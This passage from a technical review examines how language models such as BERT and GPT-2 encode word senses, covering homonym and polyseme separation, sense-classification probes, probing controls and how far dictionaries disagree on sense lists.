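The homonym's six distances are 1, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which average 3.67. The polyseme's are 6, 3, 9, 3, 3 and 6, which average 5. A single cut at 3 separates the homonym's two senses perfectly, but no single cut separates the polyseme's, because they alternate along the line. The polyseme's larger average distance therefore does not mean that its senses are better separated.

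The silhouette score ranks the two words correctly, at 0.80 for the homonym and −0.25 for the polyseme. The example is extreme because occurrences of the same sense lie farther apart than occurrences of different senses, which was not the case for "shade". But any word whose senses each cover a wide range of contexts will have a large spread, whether or not the senses occupy separate regions.

Homonyms may also have a smaller spread because one meaning is much more common than the other. Suppose a share p of a word's occurrences have one meaning and the rest have the other. In a large sample, the share of pairs with the same meaning is q = p² + (1 − p)². For "bark", Cevoli and colleagues measured an average cosine distance of 0.43 within a sense and 0.51 between senses. If the two meanings are equally common, half of all pairs share a meaning, and the spread is 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.47.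 If 95% of the occurrences concern dogs, q rises to 0.905 and the spread falls to 0.44. That is only about 0.01 more than if the word had just the dog meaning, with the same variation within it, even though the distance between the two meanings has not changed.

By the same arithmetic, "shade" could spread more than "bark" even though its senses lie closer together. The spread of "bark" cannot exceed 0.47, whatever the mix of its two meanings. The distances for "shade" are 0.45 within a sense and 0.49 between senses, so its spread exceeds 0.47 if fewer than half of its pairs share a sense. If "shade" had fourteen equally common senses, one pair in fourteen would share a sense, and the spread would be 0.49.

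Dominant meanings may therefore partly explain the unexpected order in the first study, as may the larger number of senses that polysemes tend to have. Cevoli and colleagues did not test this. A test would require sense labels, or at least estimates of how common each meaning is, for all the homonyms.

The idea also appears in work on an older measure, semantic diversity, which scores how varied a word's contexts are without giving the word a vector in each one. Cevoli, Watkins and Rastle (2021), in *What is semantic diversity and why does it facilitate visual word recognition?*, found that it did not distinguish homonyms, polysemes and unambiguous words, and suggested that averaging might hide the differences. Its inventors replied in *Semantic diversity is best measured with unscaled vectors* that, when computed by their method, it does rise with the number of related senses, but not with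 the number of unrelated meanings. They had expected this because a homonym's average depends on the distance between its two clusters of contexts, how varied each cluster is, and their relative sizes. When one meaning is much more frequent, most comparisons are between contexts of that meaning.

### "Bark" and "shade" in detail

Spread cannot show whether distant occurrences differ in meaning, so Cevoli and colleagues then examined the labelled passages with "bark" and "shade". Average within-sense and between-sense similarity differed by 0.08 for "bark" and 0.04 for "shade".

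The gaps are small compared with the distances themselves. Putting the average distances for "bark" into the silhouette formula, which has a maximum of 1, gives (0.51 − 0.43) / 0.51, or about 0.16. The result for "shade" is about 0.08, and its true score would probably be lower, because the silhouette uses the distance to the nearest other sense, not the average across all other senses.

The study's statistical tests make the gaps look more certain than they are. The difference between the two kinds of pair has a t-statistic of 186, but the 124,750 pairs come from 500 occurrences, each of which appears in 499 pairs. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger. The tests also don't measure variation across words, and a different homonym and polyseme could have given different gaps.

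The study does not give a random-pair baseline for the last layer of the larger BERT, but for that layer of the smaller BERT it was 0.37. If the larger model's baseline is similar, two occurrences of "bark" with unrelated meanings (0.49) are still noticeably more alike than two random words. That would fit with contextual embeddings keeping some information about the word form, whatever the word means in the sentence.

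The quality of the labels matters too. Google Translate used three Italian words for "bark", but *abbaio* and *latrato* both mean a dog's bark, so the team merged them. It used sixteen for "shade", which the team reduced to fourteen by merging two words that mean "a little" and two that mean "to protect from sun". For "bark", the translations agreed well with the three human raters, with an average alpha of 0.93 (alpha measures agreement and has a maximum of 1).

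Some of the fourteen labels differ in grammar as well as meaning. "Shade" is a modifier in "a shade warmer" and a verb in "to shade one's eyes." BERT's vectors could separate such uses by part of speech, so differences in sense may not explain all of the separation among the uses of "shade."

Translation systems may use technology similar to BERT, which would make the test partly circular, so the team repeated the classification with the raters' labels. Accuracy rose for both words. But the team kept only passages for which at least two raters chose the same meaning. This removed 35 of the 500 "shade" passages, presumably among the hardest, so part of the increase may come from an easier test.

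The team used a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the average and variance of each of the 1,024 numbers for each sense, then picks the sense that makes a new vector most probable. It treats the numbers as independent and adds up the evidence from all of them, so it could succeed despite the small gaps, as the flat boundary between the two round clouds did in the earlier example.

### More words and newer models

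Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, measured the cosine distance between two uses of a word in short contexts, for 112 ambiguous words in BERT and ELMo. Pairs with the same sense were closer than pairs with different senses by about 0.1 on average, a difference far too large to be chance. However, Trott and Bergen described the models' ability to distinguish homonyms from polysemes as "marginal at best". Homonyms may therefore tend to differ from polysemes in the same direction as "bark" differs from "shade", but the difference is not reliable. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, measured distances between the centroids of senses and compared them with people's relatedness ratings, discussed under the comparison with human judgements.

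Results for autoregressive models are similar. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, placed each word in two sentences that call for different meanings and measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. They tested GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on 156 to 167 homonyms and 86 to 94 words such as "mouse", whose meanings have diverged but remain related. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the average distance was 0.215 for homonyms and 0.188 for the related-meaning words. In the two larger models, the patterns were nearly the same for both kinds of word.

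Word order alone does not explain the distances. In the middle layers of Llama, the median distance was 0.55 for homonyms, compared with 0.22 for words that keep their meaning while the sentence around them changes, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

The study's design limits what follows from these results. Scott and colleagues kept only sentence pairs that led the model to sufficiently different predictions of the next word, which favours pairs with large distances. In one of their sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue comes after the ambiguous word, so "river" cannot explain any distance between that "bank" vector and the one in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Related meanings such as those of "mouse" are also unusually far apart for polysemy, so the near-identical results may not extend to words like "school" or "chicken".

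### Words with one sense and words with many

Words with many senses tend to be frequent, and many are verbs, so a difference in spread might reflect frequency or part of speech rather than senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, designed their study to rule out these explanations.

They took 418 English words with one WordNet sense and 418 with several from SemCor, with ten sentences for each single-sense word and three sets of ten for each of the others. The first set covered as many of the word's senses as possible, the second was drawn at random, and the third used only one sense. For "room", the single-sense set contained only sentences about a chamber, while the varied set also had "room to play" and "room for some variation". They then computed self-similarity in each of the 12 layers of the smaller BERT.

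In every layer, self-similarity was highest for the words with one sense. Among the words with several senses, it was highest for the single-sense sets, lower for the random draws and lowest for the varied sets. This order is evidence that sense affects self-similarity, because the three sets contain the same words and differ only in their mixture of senses. The word's most frequent sense accounted for 71% of occurrences in the random draws and 47% in the varied sets, so a dominant sense reduced the measured spread, as the arithmetic for "bark" predicts.

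More surprisingly, ten uses of "room" in one sense were less alike, on average, than ten uses of a word like "hotel" that has only one sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learns during training which words have several senses, and that this affects a word's vectors even when every sentence uses the same sense. But the lower self-similarity could have other causes, since one WordNet sense can cover varied uses and words with several senses are more frequent.

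The researchers sorted the words into those with 2 or 3 senses, 4 to 6 senses, and more than 6, and found that self-similarity fell from each group to the next. Because self-similarity also varied with word frequency and was lowest for verbs, they repeated the comparison with new groups, matched first by part of speech and then by frequency. In the first comparison each group had 198 nouns, 45 verbs, 64 adjectives and 7 adverbs, and in the second each had the same number of words from each of four frequency ranges. The differences shrank but kept the same order, and they remained significant in most layers of English BERT. The matching applied to the random draws, so it does not explain why the single-sense sets differed from words with one sense.

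Word frequency, however, predicted whether a word has one sense or several about as well as the similarity measures did. When the pair trained classifiers on this task and tested them on 126 unseen words, accuracy was 76% with self-similarity, 79% with all 45 pairwise similarities, and 77% with frequency alone. The difference between 79% and 77% is two or three words. Self-similarity did better than frequency on the harder task of assigning words to one of four groups by number of senses (49% against 41%, with 25% for guessing).

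French, Spanish and Greek versions of BERT also distinguished words with one sense from words with several, but by smaller margins than the English model, and the Greek model no longer ordered the groups correctly when they were matched for word frequency. An automatic system assigned the sense labels in those languages, which may explain part of the difference. A multilingual BERT separated the groups less clearly than the single-language models did. It also gave random word pairs a higher similarity, so this baseline was closer to the similarity between occurrences of the same word.

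This study, like WordNet, counts related and unrelated senses together. It shows that a word's spread grows with its number of senses, in agreement with Cevoli and colleagues, but it cannot show whether homonyms and polysemes differ.

### How easily a word divides into senses

Garí Soler and Apidianaki's last experiment comes closer to the distinction because it tests whether a word's uses fall into separate groups. They contrast "rock", whose stone and music senses are easy to tell apart, with "book", which can mean the object or its content and often means a bit of each.

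The standard was an existing dataset of 56 words, each used in ten sentences. Annotators had rated every pair of a word's uses from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same meaning). Two figures indicate how cleanly a word divides into senses. One is how well the annotators agree, since clear-cut senses are easier to agree on. The other is the share of ratings between 2 and 4, which is high when many pairs of uses are neither the same in meaning nor clearly different.

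The researchers computed the cosine distances between a word's ten BERT vectors. Without using sense labels, they grouped the vectors into between two and ten clusters with a merging algorithm and kept the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette score. They used that score to measure how well the word's vectors divide into clusters.

The silhouette score had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' agreement and −0.44 with the share of middling ratings. The same procedure applied to the annotators' own similarity ratings, instead of BERT's distances, gave correlations of 0.80 and −0.48. An earlier method, based on the substitutes people proposed for the word in each sentence, correlated with agreement at 0.34 at most.

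These correlations are somewhat optimistic because they come from BERT's best layer, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. They also depend on the measure of cluster quality, and two other measures applied to the same clusters correlated with annotator agreement at only 0.48 and 0.33 in absolute value. With ten occurrences per word, a rare sense may appear once or not at all.

Even so, the silhouette score measures how well a word's uses separate into groups, which spread does not. In the example on the line, an algorithm without labels would group the polyseme's points as 0 and 3 against 6 and 9. The silhouette score would be 0.47, well below the homonym's 0.80, although the polyseme's spread is larger. Applying the score to the 641 words of Cevoli and colleagues would test Rodd's prediction more fairly than comparing the words' spreads, if each word's sample contained enough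 examples of its rarer meanings.

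## Classifiers trained to recognise senses

A classifier tests whether a word's vectors can be used to tell its senses apart. A simple classifier that works on a model's frozen vectors is a kind of probe, a tool for finding out what information the vectors hold. Probes range from methods that do little more than take averages to small neural networks that can learn complicated patterns. The more a probe can learn, the harder it is to tell whether a good score comes from the model's vectors or from the probe's own learning.

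### The nearest centroid

The simplest probe for word senses stores one point per sense. Coenen and colleagues built theirs from the smaller BERT and SemCor. The method has three steps:

1. Run the labelled sentences through BERT and sort each word's vectors by sense.
2. Average the vectors of each sense. If a sense has n labelled vectors x1 to xn, its centroid is c = (x1 + … + xn) / n.
3. Compute the vector of a new occurrence and assign it the sense with the closest centroid.

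If a word never appears in the training text, the program falls back on the word's commonest sense.

A nearest-centroid classifier is linear, because the points equally close to two centroids form a flat boundary. An ordinary linear classifier can tilt and shift its boundary to fit the training examples, but this one must place it halfway between the two centroids. A good score is better evidence here than it would be for an ordinary linear classifier that the occurrences of each sense cluster around their own point.

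Coenen and colleagues tested the method with BERT on a standard benchmark of hand-labelled text and reported an F1 score of 71.1. Every occurrence gets exactly one answer, so F1 here is the percentage of correct answers. Always choosing a word's most common sense scores 64.8. The same method scored 70.1 with ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. BERT's accuracy rose steadily from the lower layers to the upper layers.

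An advantage of 6.3 points over the most common sense is more substantial than it may seem, because one sense usually dominates, making the baseline hard to beat, and WordNet's distinctions are so fine that people often disagree about them. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2021) report agreement between human annotators of 64% to 80% on three of the benchmark's five datasets. They repeated the nearest-centroid test with the sum of BERT's last four layers and scored 72.2 with the smaller model and 73.5 with the larger one.

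Verbs were the hardest to classify, with the larger BERT scoring 63.2 on them and 75.1 on nouns. This is unsurprising, since WordNet lists 41 senses of the verb "run", twelve of them for some kind of motion. Yet BERT's advantage over always choosing the most common sense was larger for verbs, at 13.6 points compared with 7.5 for nouns.

Loureiro and colleagues also merged senses that belong to the same broad domain, which raised the larger BERT's score to 82.8 and the baseline's to 76.2. The coarser labels made the task easier, but BERT still made about a quarter fewer mistakes than the baseline, as it had with the original senses. The comparison with dictionaries covers other researchers' tests of classifiers on the labels of two dictionaries.

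### A projection trained to bring out senses

Vectors hold information about grammar, topic and position as well as meaning, and all of it affects the distance between them. Coenen and colleagues therefore asked whether some directions in BERT's space matter more than others for distinguishing senses. They trained a matrix to map each 768-number vector to a shorter one, with the goal of lowering the average cosine similarity between occurrences with different senses and raising it between occurrences with the same sense. They limited how far either average could move because, without a limit, the matrix only pushed well-separated clusters further apart.

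They then ran the nearest-centroid test on the projected vectors. As a control, they did the same with a random matrix of the same shape. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Dimensions kept | Trained projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

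The best trained projection scored only 0.4 points higher than BERT's unchanged vectors, or about 30 occurrences on a benchmark of 7,253. Coenen and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy was as good with 128 dimensions as with all 768. They took this as a sign that information about senses may lie in a smaller subspace, separate from the directions that carry syntax.

The results in the random column weaken that interpretation. A random projection roughly preserves the angles between vectors, whatever they represent, as long as enough dimensions remain. Keeping 128 random dimensions lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so most of the trained projection's success at that size can be explained without special sense directions. Training improved on the random projection by 1.65 points.

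The trained projection's margin over the random one grows as the vectors get shorter. With 32 dimensions, the random projection did no better than always choosing the most common sense, while the trained one kept about half of BERT's advantage over that baseline. Some directions therefore carry more information about senses than others, but this is a matter of degree. If a small set of directions held all the information about senses and the rest only added noise, discarding the rest should have raised accuracy by much more than 0.4 points.

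The trained projection helped much more in BERT's earlier layers than in the last one. The vectors in those earlier layers evidently contain information about senses that ordinary distances between them do not reflect.

### The nearest neighbours

A centroid is a poor summary of a sense whose occurrences form several groups, like the limb sense of "arms", which a clustering algorithm split into three. The nearest-neighbour method avoids averaging by comparing a new vector with every labelled vector of the same word and assigning the most common sense among the k closest. With k = 1, it assigns the sense of the closest example.

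In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues used this method to compare BERT with ELMo and Flair, a model that reads text character by character. They measured closeness by cosine distance and took BERT's vectors from the last four layers of its larger version. Their two main tests came from the Senseval competitions, which provide many labelled sentences for a limited set of words. The table gives F1 in per cent for k = 1.

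| | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest sense | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Best earlier system | 66.9 | 73.4 |
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 |

Larger values of k raised the best scores slightly, to 76.5 and 80.1. The team capped k at the number of examples of the rarest sense, because a more frequent sense could otherwise win the vote by having more examples.

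The method did worse when the training sentences came from a different corpus. Trained on SemCor, BERT scored 73.6 on a test with coarse senses, compared with 70.9 for always choosing the most common sense. Neither Flair nor ELMo beat that baseline. SemCor has about 7 examples per sense, while the Senseval-3 training set has 33. With few examples, the closest one may resemble the new sentence in topic or structure but have a different sense. Some of the closest examples were a different part of speech, such as the noun "balloon" when the word being classified was the verb. Comparing nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs raised BERT's score to 79.3.

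Many of the remaining errors confused closely related senses. For example, the nearest neighbour of a "river bank" in a sentence about guns was a "grass bank" in a sentence about a grenade. WordNet lists these under different senses, sloping land and a long ridge, though a speaker could use either word for many of the same places. This confusion fits Rodd's theory, which predicts no wide gap between the related senses of a polyseme. But Wiedemann and colleagues chose the examples by reading through the results, and did not count errors by how closely the senses are related.

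They concluded that BERT places the senses of a word in distinct regions and that ELMo and Flair do not seem to. They relied partly on a t-SNE plot of "bank", which is weak evidence of gaps between senses. The classification scores are better evidence, but they support only the narrower claim that examples of the same sense sit close together locally. A nearest-neighbour classifier can score well whether a sense occupies one compact region or a dozen small clusters with clusters of another sense in between.

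Wiedemann and colleagues note that the vectors do not form neat spheres, and that a boundary too complex for this method to find may separate the senses. A 2019 system that added a neural network on top of BERT's vectors scored 90.6 on the coarse test, far above any nearest-neighbour result, but it also used WordNet's links to pool the training examples of related senses.

### Twenty nouns with clear-cut senses

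Fine-grained sense labels make it hard to tell whether errors come from the model or from the dictionary. Loureiro and colleagues built a dataset, CoarseWSD-20, whose senses people can easily tell apart. Two linguists chose 20 ambiguous nouns, such as "bank", "crane", "mole" and "spring". Each sense corresponds to a Wikipedia page, and its labelled sentences are those in which the word links to that page. The words have 2 to 5 senses each and average 1,160 training sentences and 510 test sentences. On 50 sentences per word, human annotators chose the right sense at least 96% of the time for every word except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%).

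The team compared the nearest-centroid method, which they call 1NN, with fine-tuning, which trains BERT itself further on the task. They report both micro-F1, which is again the share of correct answers, and macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual senses, so a rare sense counts as much as a common one. For "pitcher", 2,806 of the 2,819 test sentences are about baseball and 13 are about the container, so always answering "baseball" gives a micro-F1 of 99.5 but a macro-F1 of 49.9.

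| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest sense | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| Classifier on fixed word vectors | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| Nearest centroid, larger BERT | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Fine-tuned larger BERT | 97.5 | 95.1 |

BERT's unmodified vectors were therefore nearly as accurate as a model trained for the task, and slightly better on rare senses. For "pitcher", the nearest-centroid method got all 13 container sentences right. It also worked on text from other sources, averaging 93.8 on seven of the words in sentences from the WordNet-based collections, although those tests had between 13 and 48 sentences each.

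The baseline classifier averages one fixed vector for each word in the sentence and uses no contextual embedding of the ambiguous word. Its score of 93.8 shows how strongly the surrounding words indicate the sense in Wikipedia. A sentence about Java the island, for example, rarely contains the words typical of one about Java the programming language. A vector that recorded only the topic of the sentence would also do well, so a high score on such material does not require a fine-grained representation of meaning.

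"Bass" was the hardest word for the nearest-centroid method, which chose correctly between the guitar, the singing voice and the double bass 84.5% of the time. The classifier on fixed vectors scored 94.2% and the fine-tuned BERT 95.8%. The sentences therefore usually contained enough information to identify the sense, but BERT's vectors for "bass" often lay closer to the average for a wrong sense. The method also doesn't account for how common each sense is, which lowers its accuracy when senses overlap and one is much more common than the others. Here, one sense made up 72% of the test sentences.

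Some of Loureiro and colleagues' results bear on the distinction between homonyms and polysemes, although they did not sort their words this way. The number sense of "digit" derives from the finger sense, and the machine called a crane is named after the bird, yet the method correctly classified all 42 test sentences for "digit" and 96.8% of those for "crane". The three senses of "bass" all concern low-pitched music. These examples suggest that separation depends on how much the contexts of two senses overlap today and that a shared origin matters little, but 20 hand-picked nouns cannot establish this.

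### How many examples a sense needs

The number of labelled examples that the nearest-centroid method needs is evidence about how the vectors are arranged. When Loureiro and colleagues cut the training data to 1%, the method's macro-F1 fell only from 96.4 to 94.4, while that of the fine-tuned model fell from 95.1 to 74.2. On the rarest sense of each word, the nearest-centroid method scored 91.6 with the reduced data and the fine-tuned model scored 52.1. In a separate test that used the same number of examples for every sense, three per sense were enough for competitive results. For "mole", which has five senses, average accuracy was 89.3% with one example of each, 95.6% with three and 98.5% with thirty.

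By comparison, the idealised example has two round clouds in 768 dimensions, with centres 4 units apart. A classifier trained on unlimited examples would place its boundary halfway between the centres and be right about 98% of the time. But the average of three examples misses the true centre by a squared distance of 768 / 3 = 256 on average, sixteen times the squared distance between the two centres. A classifier trained on three examples of each sense would therefore be right only about 63% of the time, and even with 100 examples of each it would reach only about 92%.

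BERT's vectors for "mole" are evidently much easier to classify than those clouds. Either the senses lie farther apart relative to the variation within them, or that variation is confined to far fewer than 768 directions. Success with few examples is stronger evidence for separate regions than the same accuracy with thousands, because a classifier trained on few examples is unlikely to detect a faint difference between heavily overlapping senses.

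Using one example per sense is less reliable. In three runs with different examples of "crane", the nearest-centroid method wrongly assigned 15%, 0% and 27% of the machine sentences to the bird. Both methods also failed on a sentence that uses "digit" to mean a number but later mentions fingers and toes. This suggests that an ambiguous word's vector also reflects clues to the wrong sense.

### Rare senses

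Classification scores don't measure partial success. If a rare sense has five labelled examples and three of them are among the ten nearest neighbours of a new occurrence of that sense, a classifier that picks the majority sense among those ten will still choose the more common one. Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, therefore scored the ranking of neighbours instead. They ranked all the labelled occurrences of a word by cosine similarity to a given occurrence, calculated the share with the same sense among the first k for every k from 1 to 50, and averaged the 50 shares.

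One of the queries was "pull" in the sense of "pull off another million". Only 5 of the 78 labelled occurrences of "pull" have this sense, and BERT ranked them 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 41st. This ranking scores about 0.21. A perfect ranking would score 0.32 rather than 1, because there are only five correct examples.

The main test used nouns and verbs from OntoNotes, a collection whose makers merged WordNet's senses until annotators agreed well enough. Gessler and Schneider had first tried SemCor but found its labels often seemed inconsistent. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for words with fewer than 500 labelled occurrences. A sense is "rare" if it accounts for less than a quarter of the word's occurrences.

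| | Rare senses | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 | 18.3 | 69.6 |
| XLNet | 28.7 | 75.1 |
| RoBERTa | 32.9 | 78.4 |
| ALBERT | 40.4 | 81.8 |
| BERT | 41.6 | 81.9 |
| Perfect order | 82.0 | 93.9 |

On a scale from 0 for a random ranking to 100 for a perfect one, BERT scored 43 for rare senses and 62 for the others. Occurrences of a rare sense tend to lie near each other, but many lie closer to the word's other senses. Models differed much more on rare senses than on the others. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, was trained on about ten times as much text and does better on general language tests, yet it did clearly worse on rare senses. Further training on up to 2,500 labelled words from another collection raised its score to 37.9, still below BERT's.

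GPT-2 may have done poorly for reasons other than a lack of information about senses. In "pull off", it computes the vector for "pull" before it processes "off". The test also used vectors from the last layer, where Ethayarajh found that random pairs of words in GPT-2 have a cosine similarity of almost 1. A ranking by cosine may therefore miss distinctions that the vectors contain.

Occurrences with the same sense can also rank close together partly because they share a construction. For "at one point I was on about 20", said of pills, the four closest occurrences of "on" all had the right sense, regularly taking a drug, though only 14 of the 1,728 labelled examples have it. But the first three also contained the words "I was on", and phrases such as "drunk on Scotch" did not appear in BERT's top 50. Gessler and Schneider suspect that BERT gave priority to sentence structure.

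### What accuracy on unseen examples rules out

Perfect separation of the training examples proves little, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions has 769 adjustable numbers, the weights w1 to w768 and a constant b. Suppose there are 769 training vectors, each with a label y of 1 or −1. A boundary fits them all if it solves the 769 equations w · x + b = y, one for each vector. With as many unknowns as equations, a solution exists for any set of labels, as long as the points are in general position, which here means that no single flat boundary contains them all. Even with 1,538 points in general position, a random two-way labelling has a 50% chance of being separable.

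Studies of single words are often smaller than this. Cevoli and colleagues used 500 passages containing "bark", each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. With fewer passages than dimensions, a flat boundary could almost certainly have divided them in any way, so only the accuracy on the held-out half is evidence that the vectors distinguish the senses. A probe that had only memorised random labels would score about 50% on unseen examples if the two senses were equally common.

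A probe can succeed on unseen examples by detecting something that merely correlates with the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and assigning its usual label, even if the vectors hold no information about grammar itself.

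Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe relies on memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and used that label in every context, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have achieved nearly the same score by memorising words. Limiting the linear probe to 10 dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.2 points.

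The controls can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier for a probe to access. The probe also reached 96.3% on a network with untrained weights placed on top of ELMo's input vectors, so high accuracy may owe little to what a model learned from text.

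### Controls for word senses

The control task cannot be applied unchanged to word senses. A probe for the senses of "bank" uses only vectors for "bank", so a control that assigns one label per word would give every example the same label. The nearest-centroid and nearest-neighbour methods also compare an occurrence only with others of the same word, so the word's identity does not help them.

Pimentel and colleagues make a related objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, although people use it as both, so the task may be trivial and unlike language. They prefer to compare a probe's results on the full vectors with its results on a simplified version of them. Belinkov (2021) reports in the review *Probing Classifiers* that later work found the two kinds of control almost equivalent in theory and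 in practice.

A control for senses has to rule out that the probe merely recognises neighbouring words or the topic. One could give a random label to each topic, or to each word that comes directly before "bank", and test how well a probe learns those labels. The classifier on fixed word vectors used by Loureiro and colleagues and the random projection used by Coenen and colleagues serve a similar purpose. An untrained transformer would be another useful comparison, since attention mixes the vectors of neighbouring words even when its weights are random.

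Recent work on other questions has adapted the controls in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe might just detect a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. The equivalent for senses would be to shuffle the sense labels among occurrences with the same topic.

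Another approach is to ask how hard the labels are to learn. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measure this by the length of the shortest message that could convey all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message is longer if the probe has to be complicated or needs a lot of data, even if it ends up accurate. For BERT's vectors for "mole", the message would be short because three examples per sense are enough to learn the labels.

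### Readable, separate and used

If a probe succeeds on unseen examples and beats the relevant controls, information about senses can be read out of the vectors. The senses may still not lie in separate regions, as the example of the two round clouds showed. If a nearest-neighbour classifier succeeds, occurrences with the same sense tend to sit together locally. If a nearest-centroid classifier succeeds, each occurrence tends to lie closer to the average of its own sense than to that of any other. This second result comes closest to what people usually mean by a region. Even then, the regions may touch, because every point has a nearest centroid whether or not there is a gap between the senses.

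A low probe score is as ambiguous as a low clustering score, and it may also mean that the probe is too simple to detect the distinction.

A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe after the model and test it without using the model's own predictions. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. In another, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors and measured the effect on its word predictions. Removing the properties that probes could easily predict did not necessarily harm the model's predictions most.

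The same gap could exist for word senses. BERT may store whether "bank" is a firm or a riverside in a form that a probe can read, and still rely on other features of the sentence to predict a hidden word. To find out, researchers have to alter the vectors or switch off parts of the network, such as individual neurons, and see whether the model's predictions change.

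## Comparison with dictionaries

Researchers scored all of these classifiers against human-compiled lists of senses. If a model places two uses of a word close together and WordNet lists them as different senses, the score falls, even if few readers would notice a difference. Comparing the same vectors with other dictionaries and with coarser lists helps distinguish errors in the model from errors in the list.

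### Headwords and numbered senses

A general English dictionary gives homonyms separate headwords, usually marked with small raised numbers, because their meanings are unrelated. It lists related senses as numbered items under one headword. "Gum" has one entry for the flesh around the teeth and another for the sticky substance. "Fence" has a single entry, whose senses include a barrier round a piece of land, an obstacle in showjumping and a guard on a machine.

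Lexicographers often use a word's history to decide whether its senses share a headword or get separate ones. *Toward an Integrative Approach for Making Sense Distinctions* (2022) gives the example of "school". The word for a group of fish comes from Middle Dutch and the word for a place of education from Greek through Latin, so they are homonyms. By contrast, the "murder" in "a murder of crows" extends the word for the crime, so a dictionary arranged by origin puts both senses under one headword, even though a reader who goes by meaning would call them unrelated.

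WordNet does not distinguish homonyms from polysemes, so scoring against it penalizes confusing two kinds of riverbank as heavily as confusing a riverbank with a financial firm.

### How much dictionaries disagree

Three dictionaries give the verb "make" 7, 24 and 35 meanings. WordNet has dozens, partly because "make" has little meaning of its own in phrases such as "make a request", according to *What to Make of make?* (Kallini and Fellbaum, 2023). Dictionaries from the same publisher also differ. A smaller edition of Oxford University Press's English dictionary sometimes divides a word's meaning differently from the larger one, rather than listing a selection of its senses.

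Lexicographers also differ on where to draw the line between homonyms and polysemes. *There is No Need for the Terms Polysemy and Homonymy in Lexicography* reports that two lexicographers who classify the same pair of meanings will normally reach different results.

Adam Kilgarriff, who worked on dictionaries and language software, argued in *I don't believe in word senses* (1997) that publishers and buyers expect a list of separate meanings for each word, so lexicographers have to write one even if the word's uses have no clear boundaries between them. In *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, he added that lexicographers wrote these lists for human readers with various purposes, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that they suit a computer program.

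Disagreement among lexicographers carries over to the people who label texts with word senses. *Analyzing Homonymy Disambiguation Capabilities of Pretrained Language Models* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these annotators agree on less than 80% of occurrences when they use a fine-grained list of senses.

### Adding homonyms to WordNet

WordNet doesn't group senses by homonym, so Proietti and colleagues added that grouping. They took the homonyms from the Oxford Dictionary of English, and three linguists read the definitions and assigned each WordNet sense to one of the word's Oxford homonyms. For example, WordNet's five senses of the verb "list" form two groups. The first is about making a list or entering items in it, and the second is about leaning to one side.

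All three linguists mapped 30% of the words, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and is defined as κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pe is the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If Pe were 0.5, a kappa of 0.79 would mean that two linguists agreed on about 90% of the senses. The linguist who had sided with the majority most often, in 98.57% of cases, mapped the remaining 70% alone.

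This manual work covered 2,394 WordNet entries, with the noun and verb uses of a word counted separately. The other 152,893 entries have no homonyms in the Oxford dictionary, so the team put all the senses of each into one group. The number of distinct senses fell from 206,941 to 158,131, counting a synset once for each word in it. The average number of senses per verb fell from 2.17 to 1.02.

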